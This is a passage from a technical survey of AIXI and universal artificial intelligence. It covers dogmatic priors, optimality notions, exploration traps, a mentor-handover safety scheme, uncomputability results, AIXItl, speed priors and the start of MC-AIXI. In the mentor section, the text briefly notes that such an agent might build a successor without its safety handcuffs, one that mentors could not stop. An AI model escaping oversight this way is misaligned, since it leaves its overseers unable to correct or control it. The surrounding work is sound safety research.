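3. Pick a small number $\varepsilon$ and form the new mixture $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$.
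4. Run AIXI with $\xi'$ in place of $\xi$.

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and that value ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every step. The agent is then 99 percent sure that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell. Departing is worth less than 0.01 to it, even if it expects the maximum reward forever in the remaining 1 percent of cases. The agent will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If it expects less, it may depart, because the small chance of avoiding hell may then be worth more than following $\pi$.

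Experience never weakens the dogmatic belief while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to every percept and Bayes' rule changes both weights by the same factor. Suppose the left lever actually gives a reward of 0.1 at every step and the right lever gives 1. After a million pulls on the left, the agent is still 99 percent sure that the right lever leads to hell. One pull on the right would refute this, but the agent calculates that the expected loss from trying it is too large.

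A predictor with the same prior could watch somebody else use the levers. It would drop $\nu$ the first time that person pulled right and received 1, because $\nu$ rules out that outcome. Unlike an agent, whose actions determine which data it gets, a predictor gets the same data whatever it predicts.

A small change to the universal machine is also enough to create the dogma. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that ordinary programs become at most 7 bits longer on the dogmatic machine. This adds 7 to the maximum number of mistakes for a predictor of a deterministic sequence, but it can make the agent at the levers lose nine tenths of the available reward forever.

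An agent with a long horizon can fail even at a prediction task. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ is a policy that gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. An agent with a horizon of one step avoids this problem because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

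A second construction, the indifference prior, works when the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Every program on the chosen machine begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions. The mixture gives every possible scrambling equal weight, so every action looks equally good, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine looks contrived, since it has no program shorter than $m$ bits.

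### Optimality that excludes nothing

These constructions undermine two of the senses in which AIXI is optimal. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments.

For any policy $\pi$, no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Suppose one did. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can build an environment that first reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite history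 and one action. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has them, including the policy of doing nothing.

AIXI also gets the top score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence only if the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine. Someone could also rig the measure against a given AIXI by putting 99.9 percent of the weight on a world where that agent's first action leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. That AIXI would score at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action would score at least 0.999. For any computable policy, there is a machine that gives it almost the highest possible score.

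Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine. Finding a natural machine would remedy this, but they report that Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how briefly each can simulate the others, and found that no such distribution exists. Allowing only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine would still require choosing the standard machine, and it wouldn't exclude every dogma. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogma about a simple policy, such as always pulling left, needs only short interpreters in both directions.

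### Two doors

A sensible prior doesn't solve the whole problem, because in some worlds the agent can never recover from a single mistake. Hutter's HeavenHell example is like a choice between two doors that lock behind the agent. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to no reward. The left door leads to the reward in world A, and the right door does in world B.

An agent that picks the left door with probability $p$ has an expected value of $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B. The lower of these can't exceed one half, while the informed planner gets 1 in both worlds. Unlimited computation doesn't help, because the agent can't calculate which world it is in before choosing. The agent needs a sign on the door or a prior that happens to favour the right answer.

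Regret measures this loss as the expected total reward of the best informed policy over the first $m$ steps, minus the agent's expected total. In one of the two worlds, the agent's regret is at least $m/2$, so its average loss per step never falls below $1/2$. Researchers call this linear regret. They usually count a class of problems as learnable only if some agent's regret grows more slowly than $m$.

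It would make sense for the dogmatic agent to avoid the right lever if the lever really were a trap. The agent can't determine from its data whether the lever leads to a trap or a large reward, and it could only find out by taking the risk of pulling it.

### Optimal in the end

A weaker standard ignores early mistakes and asks whether the agent eventually acts as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

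$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history that the agent's own actions have produced before step $t$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that they take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

Later rewards count for less in these values. Under geometric discounting, each step's reward has a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before it. If the fraction is 0.99, the next 300 steps always carry about 95 percent of the total weight. This stretch is the agent's effective horizon.

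Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

No strongly optimal policy exists for any computable discount function. The proof uses two actions, up and down, where up gives a reward of ½ and down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking long runs of down. Now suppose a second world is identical up to that point, but from then on a long enough run of down leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never takes such a run, so it receives the same percepts in both worlds. In the second world, its value stays at least ¼ below the best available.

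Weak optimality is possible under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent lists all the environments in the class and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it also starts a burst of about $\log k$ random actions. The bursts become rarer and longer but keep occurring. The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the discount weight of step $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent of age $t$ has half of its remaining weight beyond step $2t$, and no policy is even weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter's agent isn't computable. They proved that no computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal, because a computable environment can run a copy of the policy and reward only the actions the policy doesn't choose.

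An agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality if it makes some of its choices at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that the impossibility result applies to deterministic policies. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, even though the probability goes to zero. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, as long as its horizon doesn't keep growing.

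### Thompson sampling and recoverable worlds

Thompson sampling is a simpler method that goes back to William Thompson's 1933 work on choosing between uncertain options. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the agents discussed here. The agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. AIXI instead plans for the average of all the candidate environments.

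At the two levers, a Thompson sampler with the dogmatic prior would draw the hell environment about 99 percent of the time. But it would eventually draw an environment in which the right lever pays more, and pull that lever. The reward of 1 would then rule out the hell environment. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the sampler's value and the best possible value goes to zero if the true environment belongs to the countable class the agent samples from. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it. If the agent draws a false environment in which it could earn more, it acts as if that environment were true and so tests whether the higher reward is real.

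Testing whether an option is as good as promised can sacrifice a lot of reward. In one published example, a safe option always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, and exactly one of $n$ other options gives 1 while the rest give nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an agent that plans for the average takes the safe option and loses $\varepsilon n$ over $n$ steps, while Thompson sampling loses about $n/2$. With 1,000 risky options and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the losses are 1 and about 500.

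For regret, Leike and colleagues need a further condition, which they call recoverability. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbf E^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbf E^{\pi}_\nu\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

The first term is the value available at step $t$ to an agent that has acted optimally from the start. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ until then and switches to the optimal one. The difference must go to zero as $t$ grows, even for the worst choice of $\pi$. If it does, and the discount function is well behaved, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, though the theorem gives no rate.

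The two doors fail this test because the difference stays at 1 forever. A world where mistakes can be undone can also fail. Suppose a wrong turn always requires a 100-step walk back. An agent with a horizon of 300 steps loses about the same share of its value whether the mistake comes early or late. If the horizon keeps growing, the lost share shrinks to zero. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that recoverability is a very strong assumption under geometric discounting, since the world would have to allow faster and faster recovery.

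### Trying everything

Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Once the agent is behind the bad door, all its actions are equally useless, so whatever it does is optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it hides a treasure.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this remark into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent never reaches a situation where near-maximal rewards are available forever, since it could then safely stop exploring. Under this assumption, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can't destroy itself, which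 they call incapacitated.

AIXI can explore too little to correct a bad prior, but an agent that explores enough to correct any prior eventually falls into whatever traps it can reach. To avoid both problems, an agent needs either a good prior or help from someone who knows where the traps are.

### A defence of the universal prior

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that every learner needs some bias, and that the universal prior is the best one available if its machine contains everything the learner already knows. To show the need for bias, they take an unknown function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, which maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, but only one in nineteen of the functions that fit these observations does so, the same share as for every other possible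 value. Learning from past problems which functions to expect doesn't help, because that is another learning problem with the same difficulty.

They address the choice of machine by attaching a tape $q$ that holds all the information the learner has, such as a snapshot of the web. They call the machine and its tape together an information vantage point. If the learner has access to a better machine, the tape can include an interpreter for it. Programs are then short if they are easy to reach from what the learner already has.

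They measure a predictor's loss in bits. A predictor that gave the data a probability of 1/8 loses 3 bits. Let $M^q$ be the universal predictor with tape $q$, and $\mu_p$ a rival with code $p$. For any data $x$,

$$\mathrm{loss}(M^q,x)-\mathrm{loss}(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; I^q(p:x)+c,$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the information about $x$ that the rival's code contains and the tape does not, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the underlying machine. If a rival does better by 100 bits, its code must already have contained about 100 bits of information about the data. A program with next year's sports results built in could do this. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can generate such information, even with random numbers, so nobody could have invented the rival without knowing some of the answers.

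The bound assumes unlimited computation but nothing about where the data come from. For a predictor, it settles much of the worry about the choice of reference machine. It is not enough for an agent, because it compares two predictors on the same data, and a better policy would have produced different data. The dogmatic agent sees only payments of 0.1 from the left lever and can predict them almost perfectly, so it can have low prediction regret while losing 0.9 at every step. The constant $c$ could also easily absorb the 7 bits that the dogma requires. The vantage point still requires the designer to build as much prior knowledge as possible into the model.

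### Handing over to a mentor

An agent can also get knowledge from a mentor, a trusted person or program that can take control. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen describe a version of AIXI whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it expects little gain and a large possible loss from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to $-1$ or below, one of its mentors chooses the next action. A mentor also takes over at random times, less often but for longer as time goes on, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

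If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving a reward of $-L$ at every step from now on, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L=1000$, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to bring in a mentor.

The universal prior supplies such probabilities whenever something easily described happens for the first time. If a short program reads the history and halts when water first covers the floor, the mixture contains a world that behaves normally until the program halts and gives reward $-L$ forever afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen before then is evidence against that world, and its description is only slightly longer than the normal world's. The dogmatic prior relies on the same kind of untested threat, but under the universal prior the threat covers everything new, and a mentor can lead the agent past it.

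Ebtekar and Cohen prove two guarantees. First, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but slightly more than $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. For a million steps, that is on the order of 10,000 exceptions, ignoring constants. Second, for any event $E$ that a program can recognise, the agent's own planning never triggers $E$ before a mentor has, provided that $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant.

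In the two-door example, everything is new on the first step, so a mentor makes the choice if $L$ is large enough. The agent does well if the mentor knows which door is good. In the lever example, the agent will learn about the right lever if some mentor pulls it.

The guarantees assume that the true environment is in the mixture and that true rewards are never negative. The safety result also needs mentors that never cause the catastrophe. They must know a safe action, but they don't have to recognise every catastrophe. $L$ doubles with every bit needed to describe the event. If the event takes 20 bits to describe, the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and the discount factor is 0.99, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the expected number of safety handovers is about 7 billion steps, ignoring the constant $C$. The actual number may be far lower, but a realistic description of a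 catastrophe would take many more than 20 bits.

The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If an outcome is simple to describe but beyond the mentors' abilities, the handcuffs keep the agent from reaching it too. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor could be unable to stop it. Their agent isn't computable. Any working version would have to approximate its predictions, and the approximation could change when it hands over control, as Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*.

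## Computing AIXI: the exact agent and the time-bounded AIXItl

AIXI starts out knowing less than the informed planner, which makes its choices much harder to calculate. Hutter notes that in the finite case, a computer can find the planner's best policy by testing every possible one. AIXI has to allow for infinitely many environments, and some of them are programs that never print a percept.

A similar pattern appears in planning problems whose rules are fully known. Leike and Hutter cite results showing that an agent can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the world's description if it sees the world's complete state. If the agent sees only part of the state, no algorithm solves every such problem over an infinite horizon.

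### Running every program at once

To calculate AIXI's choice by brute force, we have to alternate between programs, because any one of them may never finish. We run one step of the first program, then one more step of the first and one of the second, and so on. Whenever a program prints the percepts seen so far, we add its weight to a running total. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use this method to show that a computer can approach the universal prior of any string from below, meaning that the total never falls and comes as close to the true value as we like.

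To choose an action, however, AIXI has to compare totals, and a program that produces its output late can reverse the comparison. In the lever example, programs A (3 bits) and C (6 bits) give a reward of 1 for pulling left at the first step, and program B (5 bits) gives a reward of 1 for pulling right. Now add a 2-bit program D that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture before it prints any percept. If it finds one, it gives a reward of 1 for right and 0 for left. Otherwise it searches forever.

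For an agent that cares only about the first step, pulling left is worth 1/8 + 1/64 = 9/64. Pulling right is worth 2/64 if D never finishes and 18/64 if it does. AIXI should therefore pull left if Goldbach's conjecture is true and right if it is false. After a billion steps without a counterexample, left is still ahead by 9/64 to 2/64, but D could still finish and make right the better choice. A proof of the conjecture would settle this case, but no method settles every case of this kind, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

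We could safely stop if the unfinished programs had too little weight to change the result. But D's share of 16/64 may remain unresolved forever, and in the real mixture some weight always belongs to programs that never produce an answer. We can't remove these programs beforehand either, because, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out, no algorithm can determine which programs will keep making predictions.

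Leike and Hutter proved that no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever universal machine AIXI uses as a reference. Suppose one did. We could then put a copy of it inside an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so the mixture gives it some weight, say $2^{-1000}$.

AIXI learns to predict the rewards that its own policy gets, so its expected reward in this environment would fall towards 0 and eventually below $2^{-1000}$. But departing from the policy would always have an expected reward of at least $2^{-1000}$, because the environment fits every percept and so its weight never falls. AIXI would then have to prefer an action other than the one it takes, which is a contradiction.

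### How uncomputable AIXI is

Logicians rank uncomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Questions about a program illustrate the lowest levels:

- $\Sigma^0_1$: there is a step at which the program halts.
- $\Pi^0_1$: at every step, the program is still running.
- $\Sigma^0_2$: there is an input on which, at every step, the program is still running.
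- $\Pi^0_2$: for every input, there is a step at which the program halts.

$\Delta^0_n$ is the overlap between $\Sigma^0_n$ and $\Pi^0_n$. The computable questions make up $\Delta^0_1$, and the limit-computable ones make up $\Delta^0_2$, which includes the halting problem. $\Delta^0_3$ contains the questions that are limit computable with a halting oracle. A problem is $\Pi^0_2$-hard if solving it would answer every question in $\Pi^0_2$. An ordinary computer can't solve such a problem, even in the limit.

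Leike and Hutter place the agents in this hierarchy as follows. The margin $\varepsilon$ is the amount of expected reward that an approximately optimal agent may lose.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a margin $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Informed planner, in an environment that always answers | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |
| Planner in a known environment that may stop answering | $\Delta^0_3$, sometimes $\Pi^0_2$-hard | $\Delta^0_2$, sometimes $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
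| AIXI | $\Delta^0_3$, sometimes $\Sigma^0_1$-hard | $\Delta^0_2$, sometimes $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |

Approximately optimal AIXI is thus limit computable. It can still be uncomputable, since Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which any policy within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem. On that machine, AIXI sometimes must choose between a fairly safe reward of 1/2 at every step and a reward of 1 that arrives only if some program halts.

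The middle row of the table shows that planning can be very hard even in a single known environment. Suppose the environment draws a hidden whole number $i$, where every number has positive probability. Pulling the right lever then gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Pulling the left lever does the same if a certain program halts on input $i$, but otherwise the environment produces no further output. The levers are equally good only if the program halts on every input, so a planner that chooses left in a tie would pull left exactly when this holds. Whether it holds is a $\Pi^0_2$ question. In the full proof, coin flips also select the program, so a single policy would have to decide this question for all programs.

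Leike and Hutter summarise their results as showing that AIXI is not limit computable by default. They prove this for Hutter's original definition of value, on a specially chosen reference machine. The table uses a revised definition, for which their theorems put exact AIXI no higher than $\Delta^0_3$ but don't rule out $\Delta^0_2$. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly says only that exact AIXI "may be" as hard as $\Delta^0_3$, and adds that a variant, reflective AIXI, has a better computability result.

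In 2003, Hutter wrote that an algorithm's outputs would eventually converge to AIXI's exact action. Leike and Hutter later found that they might not, because actions can tie and because of how the original definition treats programs that stop answering.

### Ties

Ties already cause trouble for the informed planner, and AIXI has the further problem that the accuracy of its value estimates is unknown. Suppose the left lever is ahead by 0.1 in the first round of estimates, then the right by 0.01, the left by 0.001, the right by 0.0001, and so on. If the true values are equal, either lever is a correct choice, but a computer that follows the estimates never settles on one.

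Accepting a small loss helps here too. For example, the computer could keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than 0.02. In the series above, it would choose left in the first round and never switch. Because the estimates always converge, the computer can switch only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding the values to a grid. They also let the margin shrink as the agent ages, so that the loss goes to zero.

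It isn't clear how much exact ties matter for AIXI in practice. Leike and Hutter leave open whether AIXI, as originally defined, encounters infinitely many ties on some reference machine.

### Programs that stop answering

Some programs print percepts for a while and then print nothing more. The definition of value has to say what happens to the rewards that came before. Write $\gamma_k$ for the discount weight of step $k$, and $\nu(e_{1:k})$ for the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_k$ under the agent's policy. Leaving out a constant factor, Hutter's original definition of value was

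$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m})\,\big(\gamma_1r_1+\dots+\gamma_mr_m\big),$$

and the revised one is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\nu(e_{1:k})\,\gamma_kr_k.$$

The revised definition counts a reward if the history reaches the step where the reward arrives. The original counts it only if the history continues to step $m$, however large $m$ becomes, so it ignores all rewards in histories that end. Leike and Hutter call the original requirement conditioning on surviving forever.

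In one example, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends. The second gives a much smaller reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further rewards. An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the first action, but an agent following the original definition chooses the second.

The original definition also makes the value harder to compute. The agent would need to know whether a program will print a percept at every future step, which is a $\Pi^0_2$ question. With an infinite horizon, even an approximately optimal AIXI is then $\Pi^0_2$-hard on some reference machines. The revised definition avoids this question. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so the value becomes limit computable.

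One could also restrict the mixture to programs that never stop. Leike and Hutter show that this makes prediction harder too, since the restricted mixture is not limit computable on some machines.

*Value Under Ignorance* examines what the missing probability means when a program stops. If it means that the agent dies, all later rewards are 0. If it means only that the program makes no prediction, a cautious agent could assume the lowest possible reward from then on. The two interpretations give the same later rewards if the lowest possible reward is 0, but otherwise they can lead to different choices.

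In one of the paper's examples, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. A safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but each time has an even chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always taking the safe action has a value of 1. Always taking the risky one has a value of 2/3 if stopping means death, but 4/3 if every unpredicted reward counts as 1.

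### Why the limit gives no stopping time

Nobody can tell in general when a limit-computable agent's choice has stopped changing. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes a short proof. Suppose a procedure could take any converging sequence of yes-or-no guesses and always return a stage after which the guess stays the same. We could apply it to the sequence of guesses about whether a program halts, find the final guess, and so solve the halting problem.

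For the same reason, no computable formula gives a safe waiting time for programs of every length. If we wait $2^{2^n}$ steps for each program of $n$ bits, some program will halt after we give up on it. Hutter wrote in 2003 that convergence to AIXI's action would be too slow for direct practical use anyway.

Leike and Hutter did construct a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means its average shortfall goes to zero. It adapts BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's doctoral thesis. The agent estimates how much it could learn about its environment within its effective horizon. If that amount is above a threshold that shrinks over time, the agent explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it follows an approximately optimal AIXI policy for one step and estimates again.

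### How AIXItl chooses an action

Hutter's AIXItl replaces this endless calculation with one that always finishes. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per action.

AIXItl applies these limits to candidate agents, which may use any method, including the shortcuts of a good chess program. Applying them to the candidate environments instead would still leave the agent planning by brute force over the smaller mixture. Hutter calculates that this takes about $2^l$ times as long as brute-force planning in a single known environment. Even the latter can be too slow, since a chess program that examines every line of play doesn't get far in a reasonable time.

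Each candidate $p$ reads the history and prints an action along with a number $w_p$. This number is its claim about how much reward it can expect if it stays in control. AIXItl acts on the highest claim, so it needs protection against exaggeration. It admits a candidate only if there is a proof that, after every history $h$,

$$w_p(h)\;\le\;V^{p}_{\xi}(h),$$

where $V^p_\xi(h)$ is the candidate's expected reward under AIXI's own mixture $\xi$. No program computes this expected reward exactly, but a proof can still establish a lower bound for it. In the lever example, a candidate that has only had time to run program A can claim 1/8 for pulling left. The other programs can only add to that amount.

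The algorithm has a third limit, $l_P$, on the length of proofs.

1. List all strings of $l_P$ bits, and keep those that are valid proofs that some candidate never exaggerates.
2. Discard every candidate that is longer than $l$ bits or has no such proof.
3. Give each remaining candidate the history and $t$ steps of computing time. If it doesn't answer in time, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the candidate with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

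Suppose there are three candidates. P claims a value of 0.3 and has a true value of 0.4. Q has a true value of 0.9 but can only justify a claim of 0.2. R claims 0.8 without a proof. AIXItl excludes R and follows P, although Q would do better.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as the claim of any candidate that meets all three limits. The theorem doesn't cover the reward that AIXItl actually gets. Hutter acknowledges that a program may find good actions quickly but need far too long to justify them, as Q does. A candidate may also never exaggerate, yet the proof of this may be very long or not exist. AIXItl can also switch candidates at any step, and the new one may have to continue a plan that it would never have started. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game midway.

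### When no proof is available

The proof requirement can exclude every candidate. Leike shows this with a reference machine that spends $k$ steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, before it produces its output for step $k$. If it finds one, it prints a value higher than any possible reward. If the axioms are consistent, this never happens, and the machine always gives the same output as an ordinary one.

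Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. On Leike's machine, proving that even one candidate never exaggerates would also prove that the search for a contradiction never succeeds. So if AIXItl uses Peano arithmetic for its proofs, it admits no candidates, however large its three limits are. The same construction works for any other formal system that can't prove its own consistency.

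Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" as an approximation of AIXI. An algorithm for approximately optimal AIXI improves its answer as it runs, and stopping it after a fixed time gives a computable agent that converges to AIXI as the time limit increases. Hutter expected AIXItl to converge as well if all its limits increase. According to *Value Under Ignorance*, this can be proved, but the result depends on the strength of the proof system.

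*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes a family of agents called UCAI that don't need AIXItl's fixed timeout or maximum program length. They write their models of the environment in languages whose programs always finish, such as typed lambda calculi. However, any such language leaves out some programs that would also have finished.

### The cost of trying every program

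AIXItl needs about $t\cdot2^l$ operations for each action. Suppose $l$ is 100 and each program gets a single operation. There are $2^{100}$ programs, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A machine that does $10^{18}$ operations a second would need $1.3\times10^{12}$ seconds, or about 40,000 years, per action. If each program gets a billion operations, the time rises to 40 trillion years.

A hundred bits are only enough for about twelve typed characters, so most useful programs would be far longer. Even a machine a million times as fast could handle only 20 more bits in the same time.

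AIXItl may run far fewer than $2^l$ programs, because some have no proof. But it has to check all $2^{l_P}$ possible proofs before its first action, which takes about $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ operations. Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$, so this setup would usually take more computation than all the actions in any reasonable lifetime.

If $l$ is 400, there are about $2.6\times10^{120}$ programs. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits of information, or $10^{90}$ excluding gravitational degrees of freedom. AIXItl keeps each candidate's working memory from one action to the next, so if it admitted all the programs, the universe could not hold even one bit of memory for each. With the lower estimate, the programs outnumber the bits once $l$ reaches 299.

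These figures measure the cost of a brute-force search. They don't show that every way of finding good actions takes this long.

Hibbard also argues that a finite universe removes the uncomputability. A program with $n$ bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in its own code, can be in at most $2^n$ different states. If it runs for more than $2^n$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such programs. But with 100 bits of memory, deciding whether a program halts could again take 40,000 years at $10^{18}$ steps a second. Hibbard's own agent uses only programs with finite memory, yet the resources it needs to find the best model still grow exponentially with the length of its history. He considers inaccurate models, limited memory and limited speed more serious problems for real agents than the logical ones.

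### Speed priors

Another way to get a computable predictor is to give slow programs less weight instead of cutting them off. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, calls the result a speed prior. He argues that if a machine with limited resources generates our observations, then observations that take a long time to compute should be rare. Under his rule, the combined prior weight of everything that takes more than $t$ steps to compute is at most a constant divided by $t$. He also assumes that the observations themselves come from a deterministic computation, which is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which only requires their probabilities to be computable.

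Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a version with a simple formula:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum includes every program $p$ that prints $x$, $\ell(p)$ is its length and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024,000 steps has the same weight as a 30-bit program that takes 1,000.

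With this rule, we can work out when to stop waiting for the Goldbach program. Suppose A, B and C take ten steps each, so their weights fall to a tenth of what they were. Left is then worth 9/640 and right is worth 2/640. If D finishes after $t$ steps, it adds $1/(4t)$ to the value of right. If $t$ is 23 or more, this is too little to close the gap, and the agent can pull left whether or not the conjecture is true.

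The same reasoning works with infinitely many programs. Together, the programs that take more than $2^k$ steps contribute at most $2^{-k}$. Programs longer than $k$ bits also contribute little, because they need at least $k+1$ steps to read their own code. A computer can therefore reach any required accuracy by stopping at a known point.

Filan and colleagues prove that their prior predicts well if a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. For a deterministic sequence of this kind, the number of mistakes in the first $n$ bits is at most proportional to $\log n$. Solomonoff's predictor has a stronger guarantee, a fixed limit on its total number of mistakes. For Schmidhuber's original speed prior, Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound for deterministic sequences but leave open how well it predicts sequences that involve chance.

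Both priors still take very long to compute. In the worst case, the known algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the sequence, and the one for $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time. Ignoring constants, a doubly exponential algorithm needs $2^{2^{10}}$, or about $10^{308}$, steps for a sequence of only 10 bits. If a program can generate the sequence in polynomial time, the algorithms take only polynomial time for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential time for $S_{Kt}$. All these results are about prediction, and an agent would also have to plan.

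Filan and colleagues also prove, without any unproved assumption about computational difficulty, that no polynomial-time program can closely approximate either prior on all sequences. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence in which every bit is the one to which the program assigns the lower probability. A computer could generate this sequence in polynomial time, so a predictor based on the prior should make few mistakes on it, but the predictor would get every bit wrong.

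The proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses the same technique. Filan and colleagues point out that a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in one of these classes can't belong to that class. A faster predictor must therefore cover a smaller class. They contrast their prior with a method that Vovk published in 1989, which runs in polynomial time but requires fixing a time limit and a program length for the candidate models in advance. Vovk's method has no guarantee for sequences that need more time or a longer program.

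## MC-AIXI: a version that runs on an ordinary computer

AIXItl and the speed priors are slow because they still search through programs. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) describes an agent, MC-AIXI, that does not search through programs. It keeps AIXI's two parts, a weighted mixture of models and a search through possible futures, in forms that a workstation can compute. Before this paper, it was unclear whether AIXI could lead to a practical algorithm.

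### Trees in place of programs

MC-AIXI's models are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree checks the latest bit, then earlier bits one at a time if needed, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit. The number of bits it checks can depend on their values. In one tree from the paper, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.3 if the last two bits were 1 and then 0.

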